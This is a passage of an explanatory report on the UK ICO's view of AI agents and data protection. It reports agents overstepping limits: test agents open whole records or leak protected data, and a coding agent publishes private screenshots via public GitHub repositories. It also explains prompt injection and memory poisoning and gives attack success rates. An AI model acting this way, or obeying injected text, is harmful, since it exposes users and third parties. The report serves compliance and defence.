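The ICO also thinks explicit consent may be difficult unless people have a genuine choice. They might have one, for example, if the service works properly without special category data and offers more personalisation to those who want it. The supermarket could do this with an optional setting where customers can declare a pregnancy, an allergy or a medical condition and separately agree to the use of that information. The agent would not need to guess, because Maya would decide what to reveal, and she could leave the setting blank and still receive her shopping.

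### Technical limits on inference

The ICO says only that organisations "could consider" restricting an agent's ability to infer and use special category data, as an alternative to finding a basis and a condition. Lewis Silkin reads this more cautiously, and in its action points asks organisations to prevent accidental inferences and to document the basis and condition for any special category data they use.

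The strongest way to limit an agent's sensitive inferences is to withhold the data it would need to make them. An agent that answers questions about loyalty points needs the balance but not a list of purchases. Withholding data is harder when the agent does the weekly shop, because it must know what Maya buys. The supermarket could give it a shorter history, leave out pharmacy products, or use fixed rules to choose substitutes by price and type. These measures would make some inferences less likely, but the agent would be worse at anticipating what she wants.

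Another method is to stop the system from saving an inference. In one prototype that Kochar and colleagues built, a user made eight searches on subjects such as the side effects of a diabetes drug and signs of anxiety. With the privacy setting off, the system built a profile of the user's health, money, housing and job status. With it on, a check blocked every entry to the profile, and the user received the same search results. But the system still computed the inferences. If the supermarket used this method, the agent could not save the inference that Maya was pregnant, but it might work it out again each week and change her basket.

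### What agents read in tests

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents use only the data they need. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models and found that they were prone to using unnecessary sensitive information. Testing the agents while they performed tasks also gave a more realistic picture than asking the models about privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) criticises *AgentDAM* for putting the sensitive data in the agent's instructions and counting any use of it as a leak, regardless of who received it.

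In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier step, when agents open data. They gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with invented records and decided beforehand what information each task needed. In one task, an agent had to report two blood test results. It could request just those results or the patient's full record, which included a home address and national identity number. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 requested the full record.

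Agents obtained unnecessary sensitive data in between 7% and 52% of cases. The lowest rate came from a small Llama model that completed only 54% of its tasks. More capable agents generally obtained unnecessary data more often, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 each completed about 86% of tasks and did so in 52% and 21% of cases respectively. This suggests that an agent can take unnecessary data much less often and still be useful. Both models were old by late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

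### What agents disclose in tests

Newer models still disclosed too much in a test from October 2026. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The 936 tasks involved applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent using GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent included a sensitive background-check record in the update.

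The share of tasks in which an agent disclosed protected information ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Repeating each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code. This difference supports the ICO's view that the design of the whole system affects compliance.

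Guo and colleagues wrote instructions designed to make agents share too much, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. These figures are therefore not estimates of how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych (2026) also found high rates with different tests in *Capable but Careless*, where 12 of 15 agents that operate a computer for their user leaked in more than half of the scenarios.

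The agents in Guo and colleagues' test protected some types of data much better than others. On average, they disclosed 84.7% of the protected personal preferences but only 17.1% of the credit card details. They also broke Article 9 of the EU's GDPR less often than its more general rules, according to the language model that judged the results. Agents therefore seem better at protecting information that is obviously sensitive. That may not be enough in Maya's case, because an agent might protect a medical record but share a shopping list that reveals the same pregnancy.

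Agents can also disclose information without writing anything. An agent that clicks a filter for divorce party supplies reveals its user's divorce to the website, just as it would by typing the word. Roh and colleagues ran 1,080 shopping sessions on the live Amazon and eBay websites, using three older OpenAI models. On Amazon, one agent overshared explicitly 905 times through actions such as clicks and 182 times through text. On eBay, the same agent overshared more through text (58 times) than through actions (28 times), so the balance depends partly on the site. A safeguard that checks only what an agent types would miss much of this oversharing.

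### Whether instructions help

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to respect privacy, but the results are mixed. Zharmagambetov reduced leaks this way. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with an instruction that listed the protected types of data. The share of cases with unnecessary data fell by 4 to 13 percentage points (from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but it stayed above half its original level for every model.

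In a test by Roh and colleagues, telling an agent not to use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the warning may have drawn the model's attention to the details it was meant to ignore. The test covered only 13 invented shoppers and one model, so it shows that a warning can increase oversharing, but not how often this happens.

Marking data as confidential did not reliably protect it either. In 44 of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the sensitive text was marked as confidential. When they questioned the ten agents afterwards, five revealed protected information noticeably more often in these cases than in the others, and three revealed it less often. The cases also differed in other ways, so the labels may not have caused this.

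An organisation that relies only on instructions to the agent would therefore have weak evidence that it is minimising data. It would do better to restrict what the agent's tools return, then test the complete system several times on the organisation's own tasks, checking what the agent opens and clicks as well as what it writes.

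## Transparency, accuracy and people's rights over their data

People may not know that an agent has used their data, even when it uses only the data its task needs. Under the transparency principle, an organisation must identify itself from the outset, explain what it does with personal data and why, and tell people about their rights. Without this information, people have little chance of spotting mistakes or objecting to how their data is used.

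The duty extends to people who have no relationship with the organisation. Suppose Priya applies to the lettings company for a flat. She knows it has the payslips she uploaded, but she may not know that its AI agent has also searched court records and read an old forum post. Her former flatmate, whose name appears on her bank statements, has never heard of the company. The ICO calls processing people's data without their knowledge "invisible processing" and warns that it could prevent them from exercising their rights.

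When the company collects data from Priya, it must tell her at that point how it will use the data. When it gets data about her from elsewhere, the UK GDPR requires it to tell her within a reasonable period, and within one month at most. The deadline comes sooner if the company uses the data to contact her or passes it to someone else. The law makes some exceptions, for example where telling people would take disproportionate effort. That might excuse the company from tracing the flatmate, but not from telling Priya, because it has her email address.

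### Why agents are harder to explain

Agents can pass data between organisations without any person seeing the exchange. For example, the lettings company's agent might request Priya's rent history from a referencing firm's agent. The second agent might buy a record from a data broker and send back only the words "some concerns". If Priya asks where the concerns came from, the lettings company may not know that the broker exists. The ICO expects such exchanges to become more common and to make it harder to work out how and where data is processed.

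An agent may also find data, or uses for data, that nobody foresaw. If the company asks it to find out whether Priya is reliable, it could search for her name, read the forum post, and use the phone number from her application to look for her other accounts. She gave the number so that the company could arrange a viewing. The ICO cites a single BBC News article as evidence that agents already behave unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which agents opened whole medical records to find two results, support the point better.

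However an agent behaves, the ICO expects the organisation to work out how it will meet its transparency duties before processing begins.

### What a privacy notice can say in advance

A privacy notice is the usual way to give people this information. The lettings company can write much of the notice, but not all of it, before its agent starts work.

| Subject | What the company can say in advance | What it may know only afterwards |
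|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It will decide whether to offer Priya a tenancy | Any new purpose, which it must explain before it reuses her data |
| Sources | The referencing firm and the register of court judgments | The particular records that the agent opened |
| Recipients | The referencing firm and the company that hosts its files | Any other organisation that the agent contacted |
| Inferences | It will score her reliability from her income and rent history | Her score, and the facts behind it |

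The difficulty is greatest with sources. If the agent can search the whole web, the company could write that it "may collect information about you from any publicly available source", which would be true but would tell Priya almost nothing. It would be better to limit the agent to sources named in the notice, so that the company knows the limits of what it is describing, and to send Priya a list of the records the agent used along with the decision.

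Some AI developers now publish privacy notices for people who have no relationship with them. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it uses personal data when developing models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. But people won't look for a company's policy unless they suspect it holds their data, and Priya's flatmate has no reason to suspect that.

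### Fairness and reasonable expectations

The ICO says the fairness principle means organisations should not use personal data in ways that are unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. A use of data can be unfair even if the organisation's privacy notice is complete.

Priya would expect a lettings company to check her income and ask her last landlord whether she paid the rent, but not to have its AI agent mark her down for a forum post she wrote at 19 complaining about a broken boiler. The post is genuine and public, so she cannot object that it is false. Refusing her a home because of it still looks unfair, because few people would expect a post to be used this way and the refusal does her serious harm. Mentioning "online sources" in the privacy notice would make the search less surprising but would not reduce the harm.

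The ICO also warns that, as an agent learns, it may start making decisions in ways the organisation did not intend. Suppose the lettings company's agent starts giving lower scores to tenants who complain, because they take up more staff time. No manager chose this rule, and the notice that was accurate in January is misleading by June. To detect the change, the company would have to regularly compare the data its agent uses with the notice.

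### Accuracy in law and statistical accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to correct it promptly when it is not. The UK GDPR does not define accuracy, but the Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A record can therefore be inaccurate even if every word in it is true. If Priya once had a court judgment against her for a debt and has since repaid the debt in full, a file that mentions only the judgment could mislead a landlord.

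*Statistical accuracy*, by contrast, measures how often a system's outputs are correct. An agent that describes 990 out of 1,000 applicants correctly has high statistical accuracy, but the company still holds inaccurate data about the other ten, and each of them can ask for a correction. Predictions are harder to classify as accurate or inaccurate, because nobody can yet show that "likely to pay late" is false. But the facts behind the prediction can be wrong, and the company would mislead a landlord if it reported the prediction as something Priya had already done.

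The statistical accuracy a system needs depends on its purpose, according to Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's 2024 conclusions on generative AI. An agent that drafts adverts for flats does not need to be as accurate as one that rates applicants. In the same conclusions, the ICO suggests using labels and confidence scores to show users how far to trust an output. These help human readers, but they may have no effect if another agent reads the output and drops the label when summarising it.

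The ICO accepts that some techniques improve accuracy, including retrieval-augmented generation, which GOV.UK Chat uses, and chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But it argues that hallucinations (invented or misread facts that the model presents convincingly) will continue, because models predict text and do not deduce facts "through reason". This is hard to reconcile with its decision elsewhere to take no position on whether LLMs reason. The accuracy duty applies either way, since a false record is inaccurate however the model produced it.

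Accuracy can also conflict with transparency. Several agents trained for narrow tasks might be more accurate than one general agent. The lettings company could use one agent to read payslips, another to check references, a third to search court records and a fourth to combine the results. But the ICO notes that the extra tool calls and unplanned steps could make it much harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. If the fourth agent sees only summaries from the other three, nobody can tell from its output which document led to Priya's low score.

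The company can reduce this conflict by making each agent attach its sources to every statement it passes on. The final score would then come with a list of documents. This takes more work to build, and it fails if an agent attaches the wrong source, so someone still has to compare a sample of statements with the source documents.

### Errors that spread

An agent can write its mistakes into databases and send them to other agents. The ICO calls false but plausible information that spreads this way "cascading hallucinations". Suppose the agent that reads bank statements wrongly reports that Priya missed two rent payments. It saves this in the tenant database, and the referencing firm's agent copies the entry. When the lettings company's final agent checks both records, it finds that they agree and treats the error as a confirmed fact.

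Errors can persist in an agent's memory. People whom the ICO consulted warned that one false item, whether the agent collected it or invented it, could affect many decisions. For example, if the agent wrongly remembers that Priya's employer only gives short contracts, it may mark down everyone who works there. Depending on where the error is, the company may only need to reset a stored preference, or it may have to make a more fundamental fix to the model.

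The number of steps in a task also affects accuracy. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to assess an applicant, gets each step right 98% of the time, and makes errors independently. The chance of no errors is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about a third of assessments would contain at least one error. The next table changes these assumptions and assumes that checks never turn a correct result into a wrong one.

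| Assumption for each of 20 steps | Runs with no remaining error |
|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 36% |
| Right 98% of the time | 67% |
| Right 98% of the time, and a check corrects half the errors | 82% |
| Right 98% of the time, and a check corrects nine errors in ten | 96% |

Real errors are rarely independent. The same model may misread the same kind of document every time, and a false fact at step three can cause errors in every later step. If each step is right 98% of the time on average, the share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 60%, if every error falls in a different run, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same runs. Clustering gives more error-free runs than the simple calculation suggests, but each failed run contains more errors, and Priya may have to correct a dozen false statements that support one another. Accuracy per step may also fall below 98% as a task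 gets longer and the agent has more material to keep track of.

A second agent used as a check may make the same misreading and approve it if it is built on the same model. Comparing each claim with the original bank statement is more useful than asking another agent whether the result seems plausible. A person could do this for the few facts that decide an application, such as a missed payment or a court judgment, without rereading everything.

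The ICO gives no error rates for agents, so its claim that they increase the chance of cascading hallucinations is based on reasoning about how they work. The accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat and the completion rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests are poor substitutes for error rates. GOV.UK Chat does not handle records about people. Completion rates don't measure false statements about people, since an agent can fail a task without making any, or complete it and still save a false record. A lettings company would learn more by running its own agent on past applications where it already knows the facts, and counting the false statements.

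### A tenant with the wrong record

The ICO illustrates how these errors affect people's rights with a lettings example, in which an agent judges a prospective tenant's reliability on incorrect information. An existing system might use only sources the company has approved, so staff know where to look for the mistake. A future agent could choose from a vast number of data sets and draw its own inferences from them, which would make both the original error and its effects hard to find and correct.

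The ICO gives no further details, so suppose the error is a court judgment for £2,300 against another woman with Priya's name, who used to live at her address. A data broker has copied the judgment. The agent finds the judgment and the copy, and concludes that Priya is hiding debts. It scores her 38 out of 100 and sends the score to the referencing firm, and the company refuses her the flat. She may be able to contest the decision under the rules on automated decision-making, but first she needs to know what went wrong.

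#### Access

When Priya asks for a copy of her data, the company must make a reasonable and proportionate search and normally reply within a month. The reply must include the score and the conclusion about hidden debts, because they are personal data about her even though she never supplied them. The company must also give her any information it has about where the data came from.

The search could miss a lot of Priya's data. Staff who look for her name may find her application but not the agent's notes, which refer to "applicant 4471". A temporary agent may have read the broker's record and then been deleted along with its working files. The company might send 60 pages of payslips and emails but leave out the one line about debts. Priya would then have a reply that looks complete but does not explain her rejection.

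Priya might use an AI assistant to write the request. People increasingly do this, so the ICO published guidance, *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), on 11 November. It applies existing rules to matters such as broadly worded requests, false information in a request, and requests for metadata (data about data). Metadata could be especially useful to Priya, because a record of which files the agent opened may be the only evidence that it read the judgment.

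#### Rectification

Suppose the company does find the judgment. Priya sends proof that it concerns someone else and asks for a correction. She can also ask the company to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks, which means the agent should stop relying on the judgment during that time.

The company deletes the judgment from Priya's file and tells her it has corrected the error, but her score may still be 38. If the system stored the conclusion about hidden debts separately, deleting the judgment leaves that conclusion in place. Staff might defend the conclusion as the agent's opinion, but it rests on a false fact about Priya and makes a further factual claim about her. The company should remove it and recalculate the score.

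The referencing firm also has the old score. The lettings company must report the correction to organisations that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it can do so only if it knows who they are. The broker still has its copy, and because the broker decides how to use its own data, Priya may have to send it a separate request. Until the broker corrects its record, the lettings company's agent could find it again and restore the error.

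#### Erasure

Priya decides to rent elsewhere and asks the company to erase all her data. The company must erase data that it no longer needs or that it used unlawfully, but it may, for example, keep what it needs to defend a legal claim. It could reasonably keep a short record of her application and its decision for a time, but would find it hard to justify keeping her bank statements.

The practical problem is that copies of Priya's data may remain in the agent's memory, in search indexes built from her documents, in backups and in the logs of what the agent did. If the company deletes the logs immediately, it also destroys the evidence she would need for a complaint about the refusal. And if she applies again next year, an agent with no record of the mistake may again match her with the other woman's judgment. A brief note that the two women are different people would prevent this, but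 the company would have to keep a little of Priya's data.

The ICO wants organisations to prepare for such requests through data protection by design, building legal safeguards into a system from the start. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, interprets this as advice to build ways of handling rights requests into agentic systems. For the lettings company, this would mean linking every conclusion to the facts behind it and every fact to its source. If the judgment were removed, the system would then flag the conclusion, the score and the message to the referencing firm. It is much easier to create these links when the agent first reads a document than to reconstruct them after a complaint.

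### Personal data inside a model

Erasure is hardest when a developer has used someone's data to train a model. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical values, so the model contains no separate record of that person that an engineer could delete. Yet the model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The developer could train a new model without the person's data, which is expensive, or filter the model's outputs, which hides the information without removing it.

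The legal question is therefore whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, a company that stores or shares the model is processing that data, and requests for access and erasure may apply to the model. Otherwise, Priya's rights cover the training files and any output about her, but not the model.

The ICO's earlier statements suggest that some models do contain personal data. In December 2024 it concluded that generative AI models "can themselves have data protection implications", according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. It went further in January 2026, warning that demand for personalised agents could lead developers to embed personal data within models, and that third parties might extract the data if the models became public or were widely shared. That warning implies that a model can contain personal data, but not that every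 model does.

The ICO returned to the question on 8 October 2026, when it published its expectations for developers of foundation models. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO set out its position on whether these models may contain personal data, but does not describe it. Jameson's *Mind the gap*, which compares the ICO's approach with that of the EU's data protection regulators, lists "models and personal data" and people's rights among the five topics the ICO covered.

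Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO accepts nobody has yet settled how a person can have their details removed from a model already trained on them. Heaton, a technology adviser, relies on press coverage, but the ICO's own words are consistent with this account. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as acknowledging that the way developers now train foundation models poses "technical challenges" for compliance with the law. The ICO is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government.

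This is a striking concession for a regulator, because it means that some of the most widely used models may rely on legally doubtful practices. The concession does not give developers the "AI exemption" that the ICO rejected in 2024. But until the technology or the law changes, a developer asked to remove someone's data from a trained model may do no more than apply a filter.

Agents could make the problem worse, because they have access to bank statements, messages and diaries that developers could not collect from the public web. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in talks with global technology companies about agents, other personalised tools and the training of models connected with them. The lettings company has a simpler option than most developers. It can keep applicants' files in a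 database that its agent consults, and forbid its suppliers to train on them. When Priya asks for erasure, the company can then delete her record.

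## Security and the personal data that assistants collect

Keeping Priya's file in a database makes it easier to erase, but the agent that reads it could still send it to the wrong person. That risk falls under the UK GDPR's security principle, which the ICO applies to all personal data that an agent processes. The principle requires organisations to use appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Maya's shopping assistant would compromise confidentiality if it sent her bank statement to a stranger, integrity if it replaced her address with someone else's, and availability if it deleted her calendar.

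The appropriate security measures depend on the risk, the cost and the technology available. An agent that can read a bank account and make payments needs much stronger protection than one that looks up opening hours. The law does not require perfect security, so a successful attack does not prove that an organisation broke the law.

### Why reading and acting are a risky combination

Most software can keep its instructions separate from the data it works on. An LLM receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that an LLM therefore has no firm boundary between its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page.

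*Prompt injection* exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat an outsider's text as an instruction. For example, a recruitment tool that scores CVs might approve a candidate because the CV contains a sentence instructing it to.

An agent can then act on the false instruction. Anthropic says agents that use a web browser are exposed because any page, document or advertisement could contain such instructions, and because the agent can do many things an attacker would want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. Maya's assistant reads pages written by strangers while connected to her bank account.

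Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with little authority tricks it into using its greater authority on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw, but David C argues that LLMs are "inherently confusable" and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job.

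### The threats the ICO names

The ICO lists distorted goals, attacks on an agent's reasoning, manipulated reasoning and poisoned memory as security risks. It does not explain how attacks on reasoning differ from manipulated reasoning, so the table combines them. The examples apply the list to Maya's assistant.

| Threat | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted goals | What the agent is trying to achieve | It promotes one seller's machines instead of looking for the best one under £500 |
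| Manipulated reasoning | How the agent pursues its goal | It accepts a false claim that the seller needs Maya's whole bank statement |
| Poisoned memory | What the agent relies on later | It saves a false delivery address and uses it for her next order |

Memory poisoning can be the hardest attack to notice because the harm may come weeks later, during an unrelated task.

The ICO refers readers to a list of threats and mitigations from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers. The list includes new points of attack that agents might bring into an organisation, and covers security from a system's design to its shutdown. OWASP also puts prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of LLM applications should consider, according to David C.

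The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, groups the risks of agentic AI under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the same access and can approve payments. The company's logs look normal because they record the attacker's actions under the agent's trusted identity, which makes logs weaker evidence after an attack than after an accidental error.

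The ICO warns of a "compound loss of privacy" when agents interact across several organisations' systems, even if each organisation is careful with its own. For example, if a retailer's agent accepts everything a courier's agent sends without checking it, the safety of the retailer's customer data also depends on the courier's security.

### Where defences stood in late 2026

The NCSC's advice focuses on limiting what a misled agent can do. David C prefers fixed safeguards outside the model to filters that look for malicious text, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also recommends that an LLM processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Maya's assistant could not open her bank account while reading a retailer's page. The rule is sound but hard to apply to a general assistant, which spends much of its time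 reading other people's text.

In May 2026 the five countries' agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. An assistant that reads its user's bank statements and medical appointments is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, it recommended a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the agent can reach only what the task needs, with network connections blocked by default. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and a named person should be responsible for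 its operation. The organisation should be able to halt the agent immediately. The NCSC was still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

Developers have made their models harder to mislead. The table shows Anthropic's published results for several Claude models. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported those for the later models.

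| Model | Test | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
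| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The 57.1% and 2.0% figures come from different tests, so the drop between them does not measure a year's progress. In the two Gray Swan results, which are comparable, attackers succeeded about 64% less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

The Opus 4.6 results also show why the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of security. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts (1 − 0.822^8 is 79%). They needed many more, so some tasks probably resisted almost every attack while others failed after a few attempts. An organisation therefore needs to know which of its own tasks are weak, which it cannot learn from an average.

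None of the attacks on browser agents succeeded, which is impressive, but 129 scenarios cannot prove immunity. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also adapt, and they can put the same text in front of thousands of agents. The Decoder attributes the near-immunity to Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software, so another company's product built on the same model may be less secure.

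OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports progress, describing the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* found that GPT-5.6 had better resistance to direct attacks. From the results for indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, it concluded that security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model. It recommended human approval for payments, data exports and the use of credentials.

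These results weaken the case for assuming that every agent is easy to attack. They do not contradict the NCSC's advice, because an attack success rate of 2% may be tolerable for an agent that drafts adverts but far too high for one that can empty a bank account.

### A leak without an attacker

In 2026, coding agents exposed internal company material without anyone attacking them. *PixelLeak*, the original research published by the security company Glow on 29 September, found more than 13,000 internal images that agents had posted publicly on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The images came from 343 organisations (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*).

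The cause was a routine task in which developers asked agents to change how a screen looked and show reviewers before-and-after pictures. GitHub lets people attach images through its website, but the agents worked through text commands and could not use that feature. They instead put the pictures in a public repository (a folder for a project's files) so that the reviewers could see them.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that reviewers would not be able to see images stored there, and it created a public repository for the images. The same model had resisted every attack in the browser test, yet it published private material during an ordinary task. An organisation therefore has to test separately for resistance to attackers and for care with confidential information.

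At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a standard procedure within a week, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published billing records in a developer's personal GitHub account. The company's security team had not noticed because the account was outside the company's GitHub area. In 93% of cases, the images were in an account under an employee's own name.

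Glow sells security products for AI on employees' computers, so it benefits from alarm about this problem, but its explanation of the cause is credible because it reproduced the behaviour. The total of 13,000 is weaker evidence of harm to individuals, since many of the images showed unreleased features. The manufacturer's billing records belonged to a utility company, so they may have contained little personal data.

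### What the controller must do after such a breach

Suppose a coding agent at Maya's retailer publishes a screenshot of the refunds page showing the names, addresses and complaints of 60 customers. A researcher emails the retailer about it at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and staff confirm it at once. This is a personal data breach, even though nobody attacked the retailer and the agent published the screenshot to help a reviewer, because the legal definition includes accidental disclosure.

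The retailer should first save evidence of what was public and for how long, then get the images removed. If the images are in a developer's personal account, it may need the developer's cooperation. Glow advises organisations to look beyond their own GitHub area, include the accounts of people who have left, and check places where files do not appear in the normal listing. Automated scanners may miss the images because they read only text. The retailer must change any password that is legible in an image, because deleting the image does not delete copies of it.

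The retailer then has to assess the risk to the 60 customers, which determines whom it must tell:

- It must notify the ICO without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Weekends count, so the deadline is 4 p.m. on Monday. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later.
- It must tell the customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A list of faulty washing machines might not reach that threshold. The address of someone hiding from a violent former partner would, and so might a complaint that mentions an illness.
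- It must record the breach, its effects and its response, even if it decides not to notify anyone.

If an outside software firm runs the agent as the retailer's processor, that firm must tell the retailer about any personal data breach without undue delay. The retailer still decides whether to notify the ICO.

To prevent such a leak, the retailer would need a control that allows private GitHub repositories but blocks the creation of public ones. Blocking unknown websites would not have prevented this leak, because a coding agent needs GitHub. The retailer could also give agents an approved place for images and use invented customer data in its test screens, so that a leaked image would contain no personal data.

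### One provider for many services

Unlike the retailer's agent, which handled the retailer's own records, a personal assistant collects records from many sources. The ICO treats this as a separate risk that comes more from business models and product design than from the technology itself. To be useful across someone's life, an assistant might need their messages, calendar, accounts, household devices and perhaps proof of identity. Its supplier could then accumulate information that many services used to hold separately, which raises the risk of surveillance and data breaches.

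Combining records from several services reveals more about a person than any one service's records do. Suppose Maya's bank records show a payment to a pharmacy, her calendar shows a clinic appointment, and her messages include one asking her sister to come along. An assistant that reads all three could work out that Maya is having treatment, when it takes place and who knows about it.

The assistant also adds a new place from which data can leak, since the original services keep their own copies. Suppose Maya uses ten services, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that at least one is breached is about 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are is negligible. If the assistant's provider copies everything and has the same 1% risk, there is a 1% chance each year of all ten sets of records leaking at once. A large provider may have better security than the small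 firms it connects to, but it is a more attractive target.

How much personal data a provider collects depends on how its assistant is designed. An assistant can look up Maya's balance when needed and keep nothing, or it can copy a year of her transactions to predict what she might buy. A company that earns money from advertising has more reason to choose the second design than one that charges a subscription, though a subscriber's history is also useful for improving products.

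### Other people's data

The ICO notes that an assistant may need information about people its user deals with. Those people have not chosen the assistant and cannot change its settings. Suppose Tom tells his friend Maya, who uses an assistant, about his divorce through an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protects the message on its way to her phone, but an assistant with access to the screen or the app can read it after the phone decrypts it. Tom may never learn that this happened.

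Popular assistants could hold a lot of information about people who do not use them. Suppose Tom does not use a particular assistant, but one in five of his 50 regular contacts does. The provider then has access to about ten people's conversations with him, and could assemble a detailed profile of Tom without ever contacting him. It would need a lawful basis to do so, and his contacts' permission does not count as Tom's consent. Keeping each user's data separate would prevent the combined profile, though each of the ten assistants would still hold some information about him.

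### Signal's objection and the replies to it

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, made a broader objection at the South by Southwest conference in Texas in March 2025. She described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, puts the date in a calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app, and almost complete control of the device. It would probably also send the data to a remote server in a form the server could read. In her view, this breaks down the separation between apps and the operating system that secure messaging depends on. The ICO shares part of this concern, saying that giving assistants such access could undermine security and encryption.

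One response is to run the model on the user's own device, so that messages need not go to a provider's server. This addresses the concentration of data well but does less for security, because a local agent can still read a malicious page and send information out when it acts. At the manufacturer in Glow's research, the agent session ran on an employee's laptop and the images became public anyway. Signal has not treated local storage as enough either. In May 2025 it changed its Windows app to block Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen and keeps the pictures on the computer.

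Least privilege is a better answer to Whittaker's example. The agent could pay with a single-use code and send a message the user has approved, without opening earlier conversations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners criticise giving agents more access than they need, such as letting a calendar agent see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's. But narrow permissions require apps and operating systems that support them, and an agent asked which concert Maya's friends would enjoy would still have to read what they wrote.

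People may reasonably decide that an assistant's help is worth the risk. Someone with poor eyesight, for example, might gain real independence from one that reads letters, fills in forms and pays bills. That is a good reason to let adults choose such a service for their own data, but a weaker reason to expose Tom's messages, because he shares the risk without getting the help.

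## The report's four scenarios for the spread of agents

How many people end up in Tom's position will depend on how many of their friends use assistants and how much those assistants can do. Neither was predictable in January 2026, so the ICO used scenario planning to look two to five years ahead. In scenario planning, planners pick a few important and uncertain factors, describe a plausible future for each combination, and look for decisions that would work in all of them. They do not try to pick the most likely future, and the ICO gives no probabilities for its four scenarios.

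### Why capability and adoption

The ICO wanted variables that could plausibly turn out high or low, would significantly affect its work and did not rise and fall together. Its long list included public trust, liability rules and the security of agents. Staff dropped the third variable on the shortlist, market diversity, after comparing trial scenarios.

In the ICO's scenarios, agents at the low end of capability are little better than the chatbots and automated decision tools of early 2026. They do narrow tasks and fail unpredictably. At the high end, they handle complex problems in many settings, and some write and edit their own code.

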